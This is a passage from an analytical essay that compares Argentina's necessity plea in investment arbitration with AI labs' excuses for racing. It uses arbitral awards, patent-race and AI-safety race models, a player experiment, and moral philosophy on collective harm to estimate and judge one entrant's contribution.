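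Differences in membership don't fully explain why the tribunals disagreed. Francisco Rezek was an arbitrator in both *CMS* and *LG&E*, and Albert Jan van den Berg in both *LG&E* and *Enron*. Each therefore served on one tribunal that found a substantial contribution and another that found no serious evidence of one.

The burden of proof may explain more of the tribunals' disagreement, because any gap in the evidence about Argentina's contribution hurts the side that has to prove its case. Diamond points out that the *LG&E* tribunal put the burden on the investors, contrary to the view of the Commission's rapporteur, James Crawford, that a state must justify or excuse its own conduct. The *CMS* and *Enron* tribunals did not say in their reasoning on contribution who had the burden, but it mattered less there because they held that both sides' accounts were partly right.

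### The step missing from *Enron*

Argentina asked an annulment committee to annul the *Enron* award. Such a committee can annul an award if the tribunal failed to apply the law at all or failed to give reasons, but not just because the tribunal misread the law.

In a decision ICSID issued on 30 July 2010, the committee's three members thought it self-evident that "contributed to the situation of necessity" could mean more than one thing. On the most literal reading, any causal link between the state's conduct and the crisis defeats the plea, even if the contribution was tiny, the state was blameless, and it could not have foreseen the result.

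The tribunal does not seem to have read the words this way, since it described the rule as one that stops a party from taking advantage of its own fault. But it did not say what degree of fault the rule requires. The state might have to have intended the emergency, or recklessness, negligence or some lesser fault might be enough.

In the committee's view, the tribunal should have established the facts, decided what the rule required and applied it to those facts before reaching a conclusion. Instead, it accepted Edwards's opinion that Argentina's policies were misguided and had deepened the crisis, and concluded directly from this that Argentina had contributed. Edwards was writing as an economist and had not discussed the law of necessity. A policy can make a crisis worse without being the kind of contribution that defeats a state's plea of necessity. The committee made the same criticism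 of the tribunal's finding that Argentina could have responded to the crisis in other ways.

The committee conceded that neither side appeared to have argued about the meaning of "contributed", but held that the tribunal still had to apply the law. It annulled the finding on necessity, and with it the damages of more than $106 million. It did not choose between the meanings it had listed or decide whether Argentina could plead necessity. In the same year, another committee annulled the *Sempra* award, worth more than $128 million, on a different ground.

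Someone judging an AI lab could easily make the *Enron* tribunal's mistake. Google's "code red" is good evidence that ChatGPT made Google hurry, but it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI has lost its excuse. A historian can establish that one company influenced another without knowing how much influence the rule requires or whether the influence has to be blameworthy.

### How later tribunals read the rule

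Diamond surveys several later awards arising from the same crisis. In *National Grid* (2008), the tribunal accepted that the crisis had both domestic and foreign causes but put more weight on the domestic ones. It held that Argentina's economic policies had "created a fertile ground for the crisis to develop", and that Argentina had made the crisis worse once it began. Diamond found no other tribunal in these disputes that reached the second conclusion.

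The tribunal in *Impregilo* (2011) came closest to filling the gap the *Enron* committee had identified. It held that a state can contribute to a crisis deliberately, recklessly, negligently or through some lesser fault. As a matter of common sense, it reasoned, the state need not have intended the emergency, as long as its conduct led to it. The tribunal then found that Argentina's contribution was substantial, because years of poor fiscal discipline had left the country unable to cope with shocks from abroad.

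In *Urbaser* (2016), another tribunal considered the same years of policy and cleared Argentina of contributing to its crisis. It would have found a contribution only if the state had acted to bring about the crisis or "must have known" that its policies would lead to such an emergency. It accepted that these policies had made Argentina vulnerable, but did not find that they had caused the crisis. In its view, Argentina's investment decisions before the crisis had not revealed a recognisable threat on that scale.

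The tribunals in *National Grid* and *Impregilo* counted making the country vulnerable to a crisis as contributing to it, but the *Urbaser* tribunal did not. Most AI labs have similarly made a race easier to start by publishing their methods, training researchers who later leave, or showing investors that chatbots can make money, whether or not they ever pushed another lab to move faster.

By Diamond's count, *LG&E* and *Urbaser* are the only awards in which Argentina passed the contribution test. He criticises the tribunals for never asking how far back they should look. Some counted decade-old policies without considering whether a substantial contribution might become incidental as time passes and other causes accumulate. He concludes that the standard is too vague to be sound, and that almost no state could meet it in a pandemic, because states are supposed to prepare for pandemics over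 many years. Sloane had similarly written that a state which pleads necessity will rarely have contributed nothing to the crisis.

The *CMS* tribunal's remark supports this criticism. If most economic crises have both domestic and foreign causes, and domestic causes are enough to defeat the plea, the plea will almost never succeed in an economic crisis. Perhaps it never should, but the Commission could have said so directly instead of including a contribution test.

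### What would count as a substantial part in a race

None of these tribunals appears to have decided Argentina's plea by asking whether the economy would have collapsed anyway. Argentina's defence, that the crisis came mostly from abroad, concerned the size of its part, not what would have happened without it. Edwards wrote that Argentina's policies had "greatly amplified the effects of external shocks", which allows that the shocks would have done some damage without those policies. For the tribunals that agreed with him, amplifying the crisis was enough. This counts against a lab that defends itself by saying the race would have happened anyway.

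The awards don't settle whether a state's contribution must have been necessary for the crisis, because the parties seem to have argued about how much Argentina contributed, not about what would have happened if its finances had been sound. A tribunal that required a causal link, as in *Urbaser*, might use the but-for test to establish one. But the "in most crises" reasoning in *CMS* would make little sense if each cause had to be necessary.

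The threshold matters a great deal for the fifth lab, whose entry cost every lab a week of testing.

| What "contributed" requires | Argentina | The fifth lab |
|---|---|---|
| Any causal link, however small | Loses its plea | Loses its plea |
| A substantial effect that followed from its conduct, intended or not (*Impregilo*) | Loses its plea | Probably loses its plea |
| It acted towards the emergency or must have known it would result (*Urbaser*) | Keeps its plea | Loses its plea if it must have known that its entry would shorten testing |
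| It intended the emergency | Keeps its plea | Keeps its plea, unless it entered in order to speed up the race |

Founders' belief that a race is inevitable counts against them under an exposure rule but helps them under the *Urbaser* test. Under that test, a lab loses its excuse only if it must have known that its own decisions would produce the emergency, and someone who thinks the race will come regardless does not believe that. This defence is limited because "must have known" allows a judge to ask what any sensible founder would have realised. Once a lab's leader has said that being ahead accelerates the field, as Amodei has, the lab can hardly use the defence for anything it does afterwards to stay ahead.

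The *LG&E* and *National Grid* tribunals also disagreed about how Argentina had behaved during the crisis, but both thought its behaviour was relevant. By the same reasoning, if a lab slows down or campaigns for common limits, that counts in its favour when judging its part in the later years of the race, but not its part in how the race began.

Much of the evidence about a lab's contribution to the race is in the lab's files. If critics have to prove that contribution, the lab benefits from keeping its emails and plans secret. If the lab has to disprove it, the lab must show why its rivals acted as they did, which it may not know. It seems fairest to expect a lab to disclose what it knew about its effect on rivals, and to draw conclusions against it if it refuses, but not to require it to explain other companies' internal decisions.

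The comparison with Argentina is weakest on the size of each party's contribution. A state sets its budget, borrows money and decides what its currency is worth, so the tribunals could attribute all ten years of domestic policy to one party. The *Enron* tribunal did this explicitly, writing that no single administration had caused the problem but that "still the State must answer as a whole". No lab has comparable control over the AI race, whose causes within the industry are spread across several labs, their investors and their suppliers, and no company has to answer for all of them. Even if Argentina's policies were a substantial cause of its collapse, one lab's contribution to a race could be much smaller.

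In another respect, the comparison makes a lab's excuse look stronger than it is. A lab's founders could have stayed out of the race, but Argentina had to have an economy, and any government it elected would have inherited the previous one's debts. Argentina also broke its promises in order to protect people who were already living through the crisis and couldn't leave it, whereas a lab that makes the own-interest plea is protecting a company that chose to enter the race.

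A government that can regulate all the labs in its territory is the party in an AI race that most resembles Argentina. If it let the race develop for ten years and then pleaded that competition forced it to allow a dangerous release, the *CMS* and *Enron* tribunals' reasoning would apply to it much more directly than to any one lab.

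## Estimating how much one more entrant adds to a race

The tribunals in the Argentina cases disagreed about whether Argentina's contribution to the crisis was substantial, mostly without measuring it. Simple models can give at least a rough estimate of a lab's marginal contribution, which is how much the lab changes the date, speed or danger of the race, given what everyone else is doing.

### How much sooner the race ends

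Suppose several labs are racing to build the same advanced AI system, and each has a success rate of 5% a year. A lab that has not yet succeeded has about a 5% chance of doing so in the next year, however long it has been trying. A single lab would need 20 years on average. If the labs succeed or fail independently, their rates add, so with *n* labs the average wait for the first success is 1/(0.05 × *n*) years.

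| Labs | Combined yearly rate | Average wait | Time saved by the last lab to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 years | – |
| 2 | 10% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 15% | 6.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 20% | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 25% | 4 years | 1 year |

The fifth lab brings the date forward by a year, although the race was certain without it.

That one-year difference is an average. The fifth lab finishes first in only one race out of five, and when it does, it brings the finish forward by five years on average. In the other four races, its entry doesn't change the date.

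The second lab brings the date forward by ten years only if nobody else would have entered. If three more labs were coming regardless, there would eventually have been four labs without it instead of five. Leaving aside the period before the others arrived, its contribution shrinks from ten years to one. So if the lab that started the race can prove the others would have come anyway, it has shown that its contribution was much smaller, but not zero.

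The labs' combined effect is also larger than the sum of their separate effects. Removing any one of the five lengthens the wait by one year, but removing any four lengthens it by 16 years, so examining the labs one at a time would miss most of the acceleration.

This calculation depends on the lab's size, unlike the formula that gave a tiny lab the same degree of responsibility as the market leader. A lab with a rate of 1% a year that joins the first four brings the date forward by less than three months, while one with a rate of 20% brings it forward by two and a half years.

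### When the labs' chances depend on each other

The calculation wrongly assumes that one lab's entry and progress have no effect on the others' chances. Labs hire from each other, copy each other and buy the same chips, so one lab can raise or lower the others' chances.

The fifth lab's entry also raises its rivals' success rates if they learn from its products, and lowers them if it hires their best researchers. The fifth lab's own rate is 5% in each row below.

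| Effect of the fifth lab on the other four | Their yearly rate each | Average wait | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4.0 years | 12 months earlier |
| They learn from it | 6% | 3.4 years | 19 months earlier |
| They lose some staff to it | 4% | 4.8 years | 3 months earlier |
| They lose more staff to it | 3.5% | 5.3 years | 3 months later |

A change of one percentage point in the rivals' rates matters a great deal because there are four rivals. When founders leave a rival to start a new lab, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, their departure may at first slow that rival by almost as much as the new lab adds to the race. Later, the new lab may speed up its rivals once they can study its products.

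The labs may also be waiting for the same thing. If no lab can succeed until a new generation of chips arrives in six years, and every lab can succeed as soon as it does, then success takes six years whether there is one lab or five, and the fifth lab doesn't speed up the race.

Shared uncertainty has the opposite effect. Suppose nobody knows whether the problem is easy or hard, and the two are equally likely. Each lab has a rate of 9% if it is easy and 1% if it is hard, so the average rate is still 5%. But the fifth lab now saves about seven months if the problem is easy and five years if it is hard, an average of 2.8 years instead of one. Extra labs matter most when progress is slow, and the simple calculation doesn't account for this because it uses only the average rate.

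### Rivals that change their spending

The discussion so far has assumed that rivals do not deliberately respond to the entrant. Economists have studied such responses in models of patent races, where firms compete to make an invention and the first to succeed gets the whole reward. Two of the best-known models give opposite results for how a firm responds when another enters.

In the earlier one, by Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm pays for its research at the start. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *x* the firm's spending, *h* the success rate this buys, *a* the combined rate of its rivals and *r* the interest rate. The firm's expected profit is

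*V* × *h* / (*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x*.

A new rival increases *a*, so the firm is less likely to win and each extra pound it spends on research has a smaller expected return. Every firm therefore spends less, but the first success still comes sooner because the newcomer's effort more than makes up for the cuts.

Lee and Wilde (1980) changed the way firms pay, in a reformulation that has the same main title as Loury's article. Their firms spend at a steady rate until somebody wins. Leaving out a fixed cost of entry, expected profit becomes

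(*V* × *h* − *x*) / (*a* + *h* + *r*).

Now a new rival reduces the expected cost as well as the expected prize, because the race will probably end sooner and nobody will have to pay for as long. In *Innovation and product market concentration*, Delbono and Lambertini (2022) quote the economist Jennifer Reinganum's explanation that the net effect is a stronger incentive to invest. One explanation is that a firm that wins today gets the prize but gives up its chance of winning later. The more rivals it has, the less that later chance is worth, and the more it gains by hurrying.

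The disagreement can be measured with an example in which four labs have each settled on a rate of 5%, a lab must quadruple its spending to double its rate, and the interest rate is 5%. If a fifth lab enters under Loury's assumptions, each lab cuts its rate to about 4.6% and the wait falls from 5 years to 4.3, so the entrant brings the date forward by eight months. Under Lee and Wilde's assumptions, each lab raises its rate to about 5.1% and the wait falls to 3.9 years, which brings the date forward by 13 months. Without any response, the entrant would bring it forward by 12 months, so in this example the entrant's own effort matters more than the response to it.

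AI labs pay in both ways. They commit large sums to data centres in advance, as in Loury's model. They also have running costs, such as salaries and rented computing power, which they can stop paying when the race is over, as in Lee and Wilde's model.

A bigger problem is that the loser gets nothing in both models. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms that imitate the winner collect a smaller reward. She found that more rivals lead to more effort if the winner keeps everything, but may lead to less if imitators also gain. Imitators probably do gain in AI, where followers have matched some leading models within months.

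These models also assume that past work doesn't count, so a firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. When past work does count, the result depends on how far behind the entrant is. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed models in which a firm is sure to succeed once it has done enough research. A leader in such a race can ignore entrants that start too far behind, so they don't affect its pace. In other models, where discovery is uncertain, a firm that is behind may work harder to catch up, while the leader relies on what it already knows and works less. Gilbert concluded that economic theory makes no prediction about competition and innovation that holds under all conditions.

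Delbono and Lambertini found a similar variety within a single model. They took Lee and Wilde's race and made the firms compete in selling a product before and after the invention, so that each additional firm also reduces everyone's profits. When research was unproductive or firms were impatient, total research spending fell with every entrant. When research was productive, total spending kept rising with the number of firms if the invention was a large improvement, but rose and then fell if it was a small one. AI looks more like productive research aimed at a large improvement, in which case entrants add to the total. Even where total spending falls, the invention can still arrive sooner, because in this model several firms that each spend a little can be faster than one that spends a lot.

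A late entrant could use some of these results to argue that it has little effect on the race's speed. The argument is strongest for a lab that is far behind and that nobody copies, and weakest for one level with the leaders.

### How an extra team affects safety

A race can become more dangerous without becoming any faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

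A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, and all choose the same safety level:

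1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is *d* × *s* × *e*/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *d*. The expected loss is *d*/*n*.
4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

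The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*e* × *n*) when μ is smaller than *e* × *n*. If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three, 75% with four and 80% with five. A team with no rivals has no reason to cut its safety, so its risk is zero.

The second team therefore adds 50 percentage points and the fifth adds 5, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the waiting times, where the second lab saved ten years and the fifth saved one. In both calculations, the contribution of each new entrant shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The fifth team adds five points because all five teams, including the four that were there before, now choose a safety level of 0.20 instead of 0.25, not because the fifth is unusually careless.

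The pattern depends on what the teams know and what is at stake. The table gives the risk, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for a fierce race (μ = 1, *e* = 1) and a milder one (μ = 4, *e* = 0.5).

| Teams | Fierce race, nobody's skill known | Fierce race, each knows its own skill | Milder race, each knows its own skill | Milder race, everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
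| 2 | 50% | 67% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 4.0% | 27% |

In the milder race where each team knows only its own skill, adding a third team lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only low-skill teams take risks, and that the winner is less likely to have low skill when there are more teams. A lab could use this to argue that its entry reduced the danger. But the same formula gives a higher risk with five teams than with four, because each team also becomes more willing to take risks as the number of teams grows.

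The last column probably comes closest to the situation of today's AI labs. The labs publish test scores, which analysts compare within days or weeks, so each lab has a fair idea of how its rivals are doing. When every team knows everyone's skill, each additional team increases the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information makes the race more dangerous. In the milder race, the risk would be zero if no team knew anyone's skill.

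Enmity matters for the third-party plea. A lab that says it must race because a rival's victory would be terrible is saying its *e* is high. In the fierce race with five teams and no information, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 80% to 60%, while removing one team reduces it only to 75%. So labs that persuade each other that only their own victory is acceptable may add more danger by raising enmity than by entering the race.

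These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real labs, and the model leaves out dates, governments and anything that happens after the first powerful AI. It also makes every team equally willing to trade safety for speed, so it can't represent an entrant more careful than the rest or show whether such an entrant would be justified in joining.

### An AI race with real players

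In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, from 172 pairs. These 338 people made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

Each player ran an imaginary company competing with one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%,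 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In the two groups with higher risk, two players who both always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who both always chose Unsafe could expect only 27 each at a maximum risk of 60% and 7 at a maximum of 90%. Yet after the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in each of these groups, compared with 64% in the group with a maximum of 10%.

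Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction came true. They then searched the data for other patterns, so their main findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was imitation, with players more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a model with separate terms for each influence, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the fullest model, they were about 1.8 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe. But in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the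 apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The finding in the title is weaker. In the fullest model, when both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

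If falling behind makes people less careful, an entrant that takes the lead can make its rivals more reckless without being reckless itself. It would then add more danger than an entrant that stays at the back. Google's response to ChatGPT fits this pattern, since Google hurried when it found itself behind. But the experiment is weak evidence for a general rule.

It also cannot show how much danger one more entrant adds, because every race had two players and there were no races of other sizes to compare them with. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition constant and that their results show associations between one round and the next, not causes.

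The results are also hard to apply to real labs for several other reasons. The players risked only their own winnings of a few pounds, while an AI lab also puts people outside the company at risk. The players could not talk to their rival, sign an agreement or ask a government for common rules, and they had no staff who might object and no reputation to lose. A player who finished behind could not suffer a setback, so anyone who was losing risked little by being reckless, whereas a lab in third place can still release a dangerous model.

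### Entrants that bring in others

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that each lab decides whether to race independently of the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. They are mainly concerned with powerful countries, and argue that it is in no country's interest to try to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every intellectual task.

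They argue that racing spreads because a country that races may convince its opponent that it must race too or risk domination, and that the two could never agree to hold back. Expecting a race can then cause one, as it did with the three labs that each entered because they expected the others to.

They illustrate the choice with a payoff table. If neither country races, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally shows how much depends on how one country's choice affects its opponent.

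If the opponent's decision were fixed, racing would never be worse than holding back, and it would be better if the opponent raced. But suppose the opponent has a 40% chance of racing if the first country holds back and a 70% chance if it races. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, so holding back is better. If racing raised that chance only to 50%, racing would be worth 2.0 and would be better. With these payoffs, holding back is better only if racing makes the opponent more than 1.5 times as likely to race.

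Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its opponent will race no matter what, because they think no real actor is in that situation. A lab that says the race would have happened anyway is claiming to be in exactly that situation, so it needs evidence for a certainty that they consider unrealistic.

They also deny that a race to AGI was under way in 2025. They point out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and that many advanced models were open-weight. This is better evidence about governments than about companies, which can race each other while their governments do not. But if governments were not yet racing, a lab that urged its own government to win the race may have been helping to start a second race, between governments, alongside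 the commercial one.

For companies, the first calculation can also include the chance that an entrant attracts others. Suppose the second lab's entry has a 50% chance of bringing in three more labs that would otherwise have stayed out. Its expected contribution rises from 10 years to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13 years. If the fifth lab has a 20% chance of bringing in a sixth, its expected contribution rises only from 12 months to about 14. The second lab's contribution rises more because it has more potential rivals left to attract, and because each early entrant shortens the wait by more than a later one does.

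## Whether a contribution that changes nothing can still be a fault

In the waiting-time calculations, every lab that entered made the race end sooner, though the fifth did so by only a year. It is harder to fault a lab whose entry affected neither whether there was a race nor how fast it went.

A lab's contribution to a race could change nothing in two ways. Suppose an investor wants to back one new lab to compete with the existing four, A to D. Two teams, E and F, apply with the same skills, plans and attitude to risk. He funds E, but if E had withdrawn, he would have funded F the same day. Either way, a fifth lab enters and testing falls from nine weeks to eight, so E made no difference because F would have taken its place. Alternatively, the fifth lab might be so small that its rivals never notice it and go on testing for nine weeks, in which case its entry has no effect on anyone.

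Both labs can argue that entering the race was not a fault. If they are right, they keep their excuse even under an exposure rule, because the prior conduct has to be blameworthy. Either lab would still need an excuse for later releasing a dangerous model, but the question here is only whether it was at fault for entering.

### The argument from making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In a typical case, a scientist takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because someone else would take it if she refused. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on the article, Glover judged acts by their consequences and accepted that an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong, but he thought that people often wrongly claim to make no difference.

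One mistake people make in judging small contributions is what Glover called a size illusion. A donor to famine relief may conclude that because the gift will not end the famine, it makes no significant difference to anyone, although it might save a life. A lab can make the same mistake about harm. If its entry into the race adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill eight billion people, the total risk barely changes, but the expected loss rises by 800,000 lives.

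Another mistake involves harms that build up in steps too small for anyone to notice. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they feel qualms, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. As Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover, they leave "pleased to have done no harm", because nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. But each plate held a hundred beans, so the villagers have again lost all their lunches. Glover concluded that we should hold each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch, and he called this the principle of divisibility.

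Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects to dividing up results in this way. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. If we credit each with five lives, the fifth person seems to do more good by staying than by leaving to save someone else who would otherwise die. In fact she should leave, since the 25 will survive without her. Glover would probably agree about this case, because he applied his principle only to harms that build up gradually, not to cases with a sharp threshold, such as elections.

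Under the principle of divisibility, a lab would be at fault if it shortened everyone's testing by a few minutes that nobody missed. But E isn't at fault under this principle, because F would have done the same harm if E hadn't.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, developed the argument about substitutes in detail. If Sophie, a charity doctor, saves ten lives a week, and the person who would otherwise have had her job would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill applied the same subtraction to harm. If Sophie instead becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary, she causes no more carbon dioxide emissions than her replacement would have. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off.

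This argument could support a third-party plea from a lab that displaced a more careless one, but not from E, because F would have been just as careful. E can say only that it made nobody worse off, and MacAskill doesn't claim that this is always enough. He refuses to defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, even if someone else would otherwise do the job. He also recognises that a replacement might have harmed different people, in which case some victims are worse off. In such cases he requires the harm to be unintended, and either smaller than the harm the replacement would have caused or far outweighed by the good.

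The argument also works better for employees than for founders. A company that advertises one engineering job will usually fill it, so whoever takes the job does so in place of another candidate. But an AI race has no fixed number of places, and a real investor might have funded both teams or neither.

Even for employees, the subtraction is too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, pointed out that a replacement leaves a gap somewhere else, which another person may fill, and so on. If the investor had funded F, for example, E's researchers might have become teachers. Since he funded E, F's researchers might instead join A and B and speed them up. In that case, E's entry did affect the race, though only through people who never worked there.

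80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd helped to found, later played the argument down in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It said that anyone relying on replaceability to show that a job has little impact would need a much more detailed analysis, and that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable.

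A lab that can prove it changed nothing has a respectable defence. In *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagines that everyone else is determined to cause a collective harm and certain to succeed whatever you do. He thinks it sensible to say that you need not make a useless gesture, because the fault lies with the others. But he adds that a moral theory has a problem if people can all follow it successfully and still cause the harm together. This problem arises if five labs each enter the race because the other four are certain to, and then none of them can say that the fault lies only with the others.

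### Being one of a set

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each turn the dial of an electric shock machine by one notch. The victim can't feel any single turn, but after a thousand he is in agony. By the same reasoning, a lab might be at fault because the labs together made the world less safe.

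Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why someone who made no difference belongs to the set. Parfit had suggested that the set is the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. But this clears E. If A, B, C and D had all stayed out, E would have had nobody to race. If E and any three of the others had stayed out, F would have entered and raced the one that was left. So the smallest group that could have prevented the race is A to D, without E. Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted his rules for choosing the group left out the acts he wanted to include.

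The NESS test identifies the members of the set more plausibly, because it depends on what actually happened and not on F. E's entry was one of the conditions that were together enough for the race. But Nefsky's deeper objection is that belonging to the set can't make an act wrong if the act did nothing useful towards the result. She imagines people pushing a car uphill. One of them, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old, and however hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and nobody else's work gets easier. Nefsky doubts that pushing could be Small's fair share of the work, since it isn't a real share of the work.

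Small is a good model for the unnoticed lab but not for E. E hired researchers and released products, and its rivals cut a week from their testing in response. E contributed a full share to the race, and its only defence is that F would have contributed just as much. Nefsky's objection to Parfit therefore gives the unnoticed lab a much better defence than it gives E.

### A small chance of making a large difference

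Kagan thinks that most people who claim to make no difference have ignored a small chance of making a large one. In his example, a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who doesn't know how many others will buy chickens that day has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an extra order, which means suffering for 25 more chickens. The expected harm of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken for each customer.

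A start-up could be in the shopper's position. Suppose the leading labs cut their testing by ten days each time a tenth new competitor enters, and don't react to the others. A founder who doesn't know how many others will enter this year has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering a cut, so the expected loss from entering is 1/10 × 10 days, or one day of testing.

If 17 start-ups enter that year, the labs cut their testing once, by ten days. They would have done the same if only 16 had entered, so no single one of the 17 changed the outcome. If 20 had entered, the labs would have made a second cut, and each start-up would have been decisive because 19 would not have been enough to cause it. The founders took the same risk in both cases. Someone who fires a gun into a dark room is reckless even if the room turns out to be empty, and a lab that finds it changed nothing may likewise have been lucky.

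Critics of this answer dispute the size of the chance. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues against how Kagan and others use expected consequences. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell reports that Nefsky cites Budolfson's point about buffers. A supply chain has slack, and someone who knows about it may be confident that one purchase is nowhere near a threshold. If our founder had good evidence that the chance was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, the expected loss would fall from a day to about a quarter of an hour.

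However, slack doesn't reduce the average effect per entrant. If ten entrants together shorten testing by ten days, the average is one day each, and a founder who claims to be far below that average must have had special information when entering. Shoppers almost never have such information, but a founder might, because there are few leading labs and analysts follow them closely. The same information could also show that the lab was close to a threshold.

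Nefsky also denies that there is always a chance of making a difference. Kagan argues that Parfit's victim must feel a change at some notch, because he would report no pain at the start and pain at the end, so his answer has to change somewhere. Each torturer may therefore be the one who changes it. Nefsky replies that we can't rule out cases in which no single act could make any difference. This dispute about imperceptible pain matters less for labs, because rivals cut testing by whole days or weeks, which anyone with access to their schedules can count.

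Kagan concedes a limit to his answer. He imagines having proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. A 67th purchase can't trigger an order, so his theory gives no reason against it, apart from side effects such as encouraging other people to eat chicken. E's founders would have been in the same position if they had known for certain that the investor would otherwise fund an identical team. If they found out about F only years later, they knowingly risked adding a fifth lab to the race. E can still reply that its founders reasonably expected to do more good than harm, but that is the separate defence that the risk was worth taking.

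### Taking part on purpose

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz tries to explain complicity without relying on whether a person's contribution changes the outcome. He argues that people act together when each intends to do a part in a shared project, and that each is then accountable for what the group does. If several friends build a sandcastle, the one who fetches the water can say "we built it" even if the others could have fetched their own.

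Nefsky discusses Kutz's example of two people having a picnic. While one of them gets the drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins the flowers. Kutz thinks the one who fetched the drinks owes the gardener some response, such as an apology, because it was her picnic too. But she did nothing wrong. A person can therefore be accountable in Kutz's sense without being at fault, and a critic who wants to take away a lab's excuse has to show that the lab is at fault.

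A supporter of Kutz can answer that the picnicker had no reason to expect any damage, whereas someone who knows that a project will do harm ought to stay out of it. This answer works well inside a company. An engineer who trains a dangerous model intends to do her part in building it, and cannot disclaim responsibility for the result by pointing out that the company had 50 other engineers.

Kutz's view works less well between companies. Two drivers who agree to race each other down a public road are acting together, and if one of them kills a pedestrian, the other is plausibly complicit. Rival AI labs have made no such agreement, and each would be glad if the others gave up. Kutz calls such harms unstructured, because they result from what many people do without any shared project, like the damage from traffic fumes. So on his view E's founders are accountable for what E does, but it's doubtful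 that they are accountable for the race.

Nefsky's car-pushing objection also applies here, because if an act can't affect the outcome, it's hard to see how anyone could do it in order to contribute. Kutz sometimes allows for contributions that only express support for a project. Nefsky answers that someone could then take part just as well by wearing a T-shirt with a slogan. Nobody would blame a person for the AI race because they wore a lab's T-shirt.

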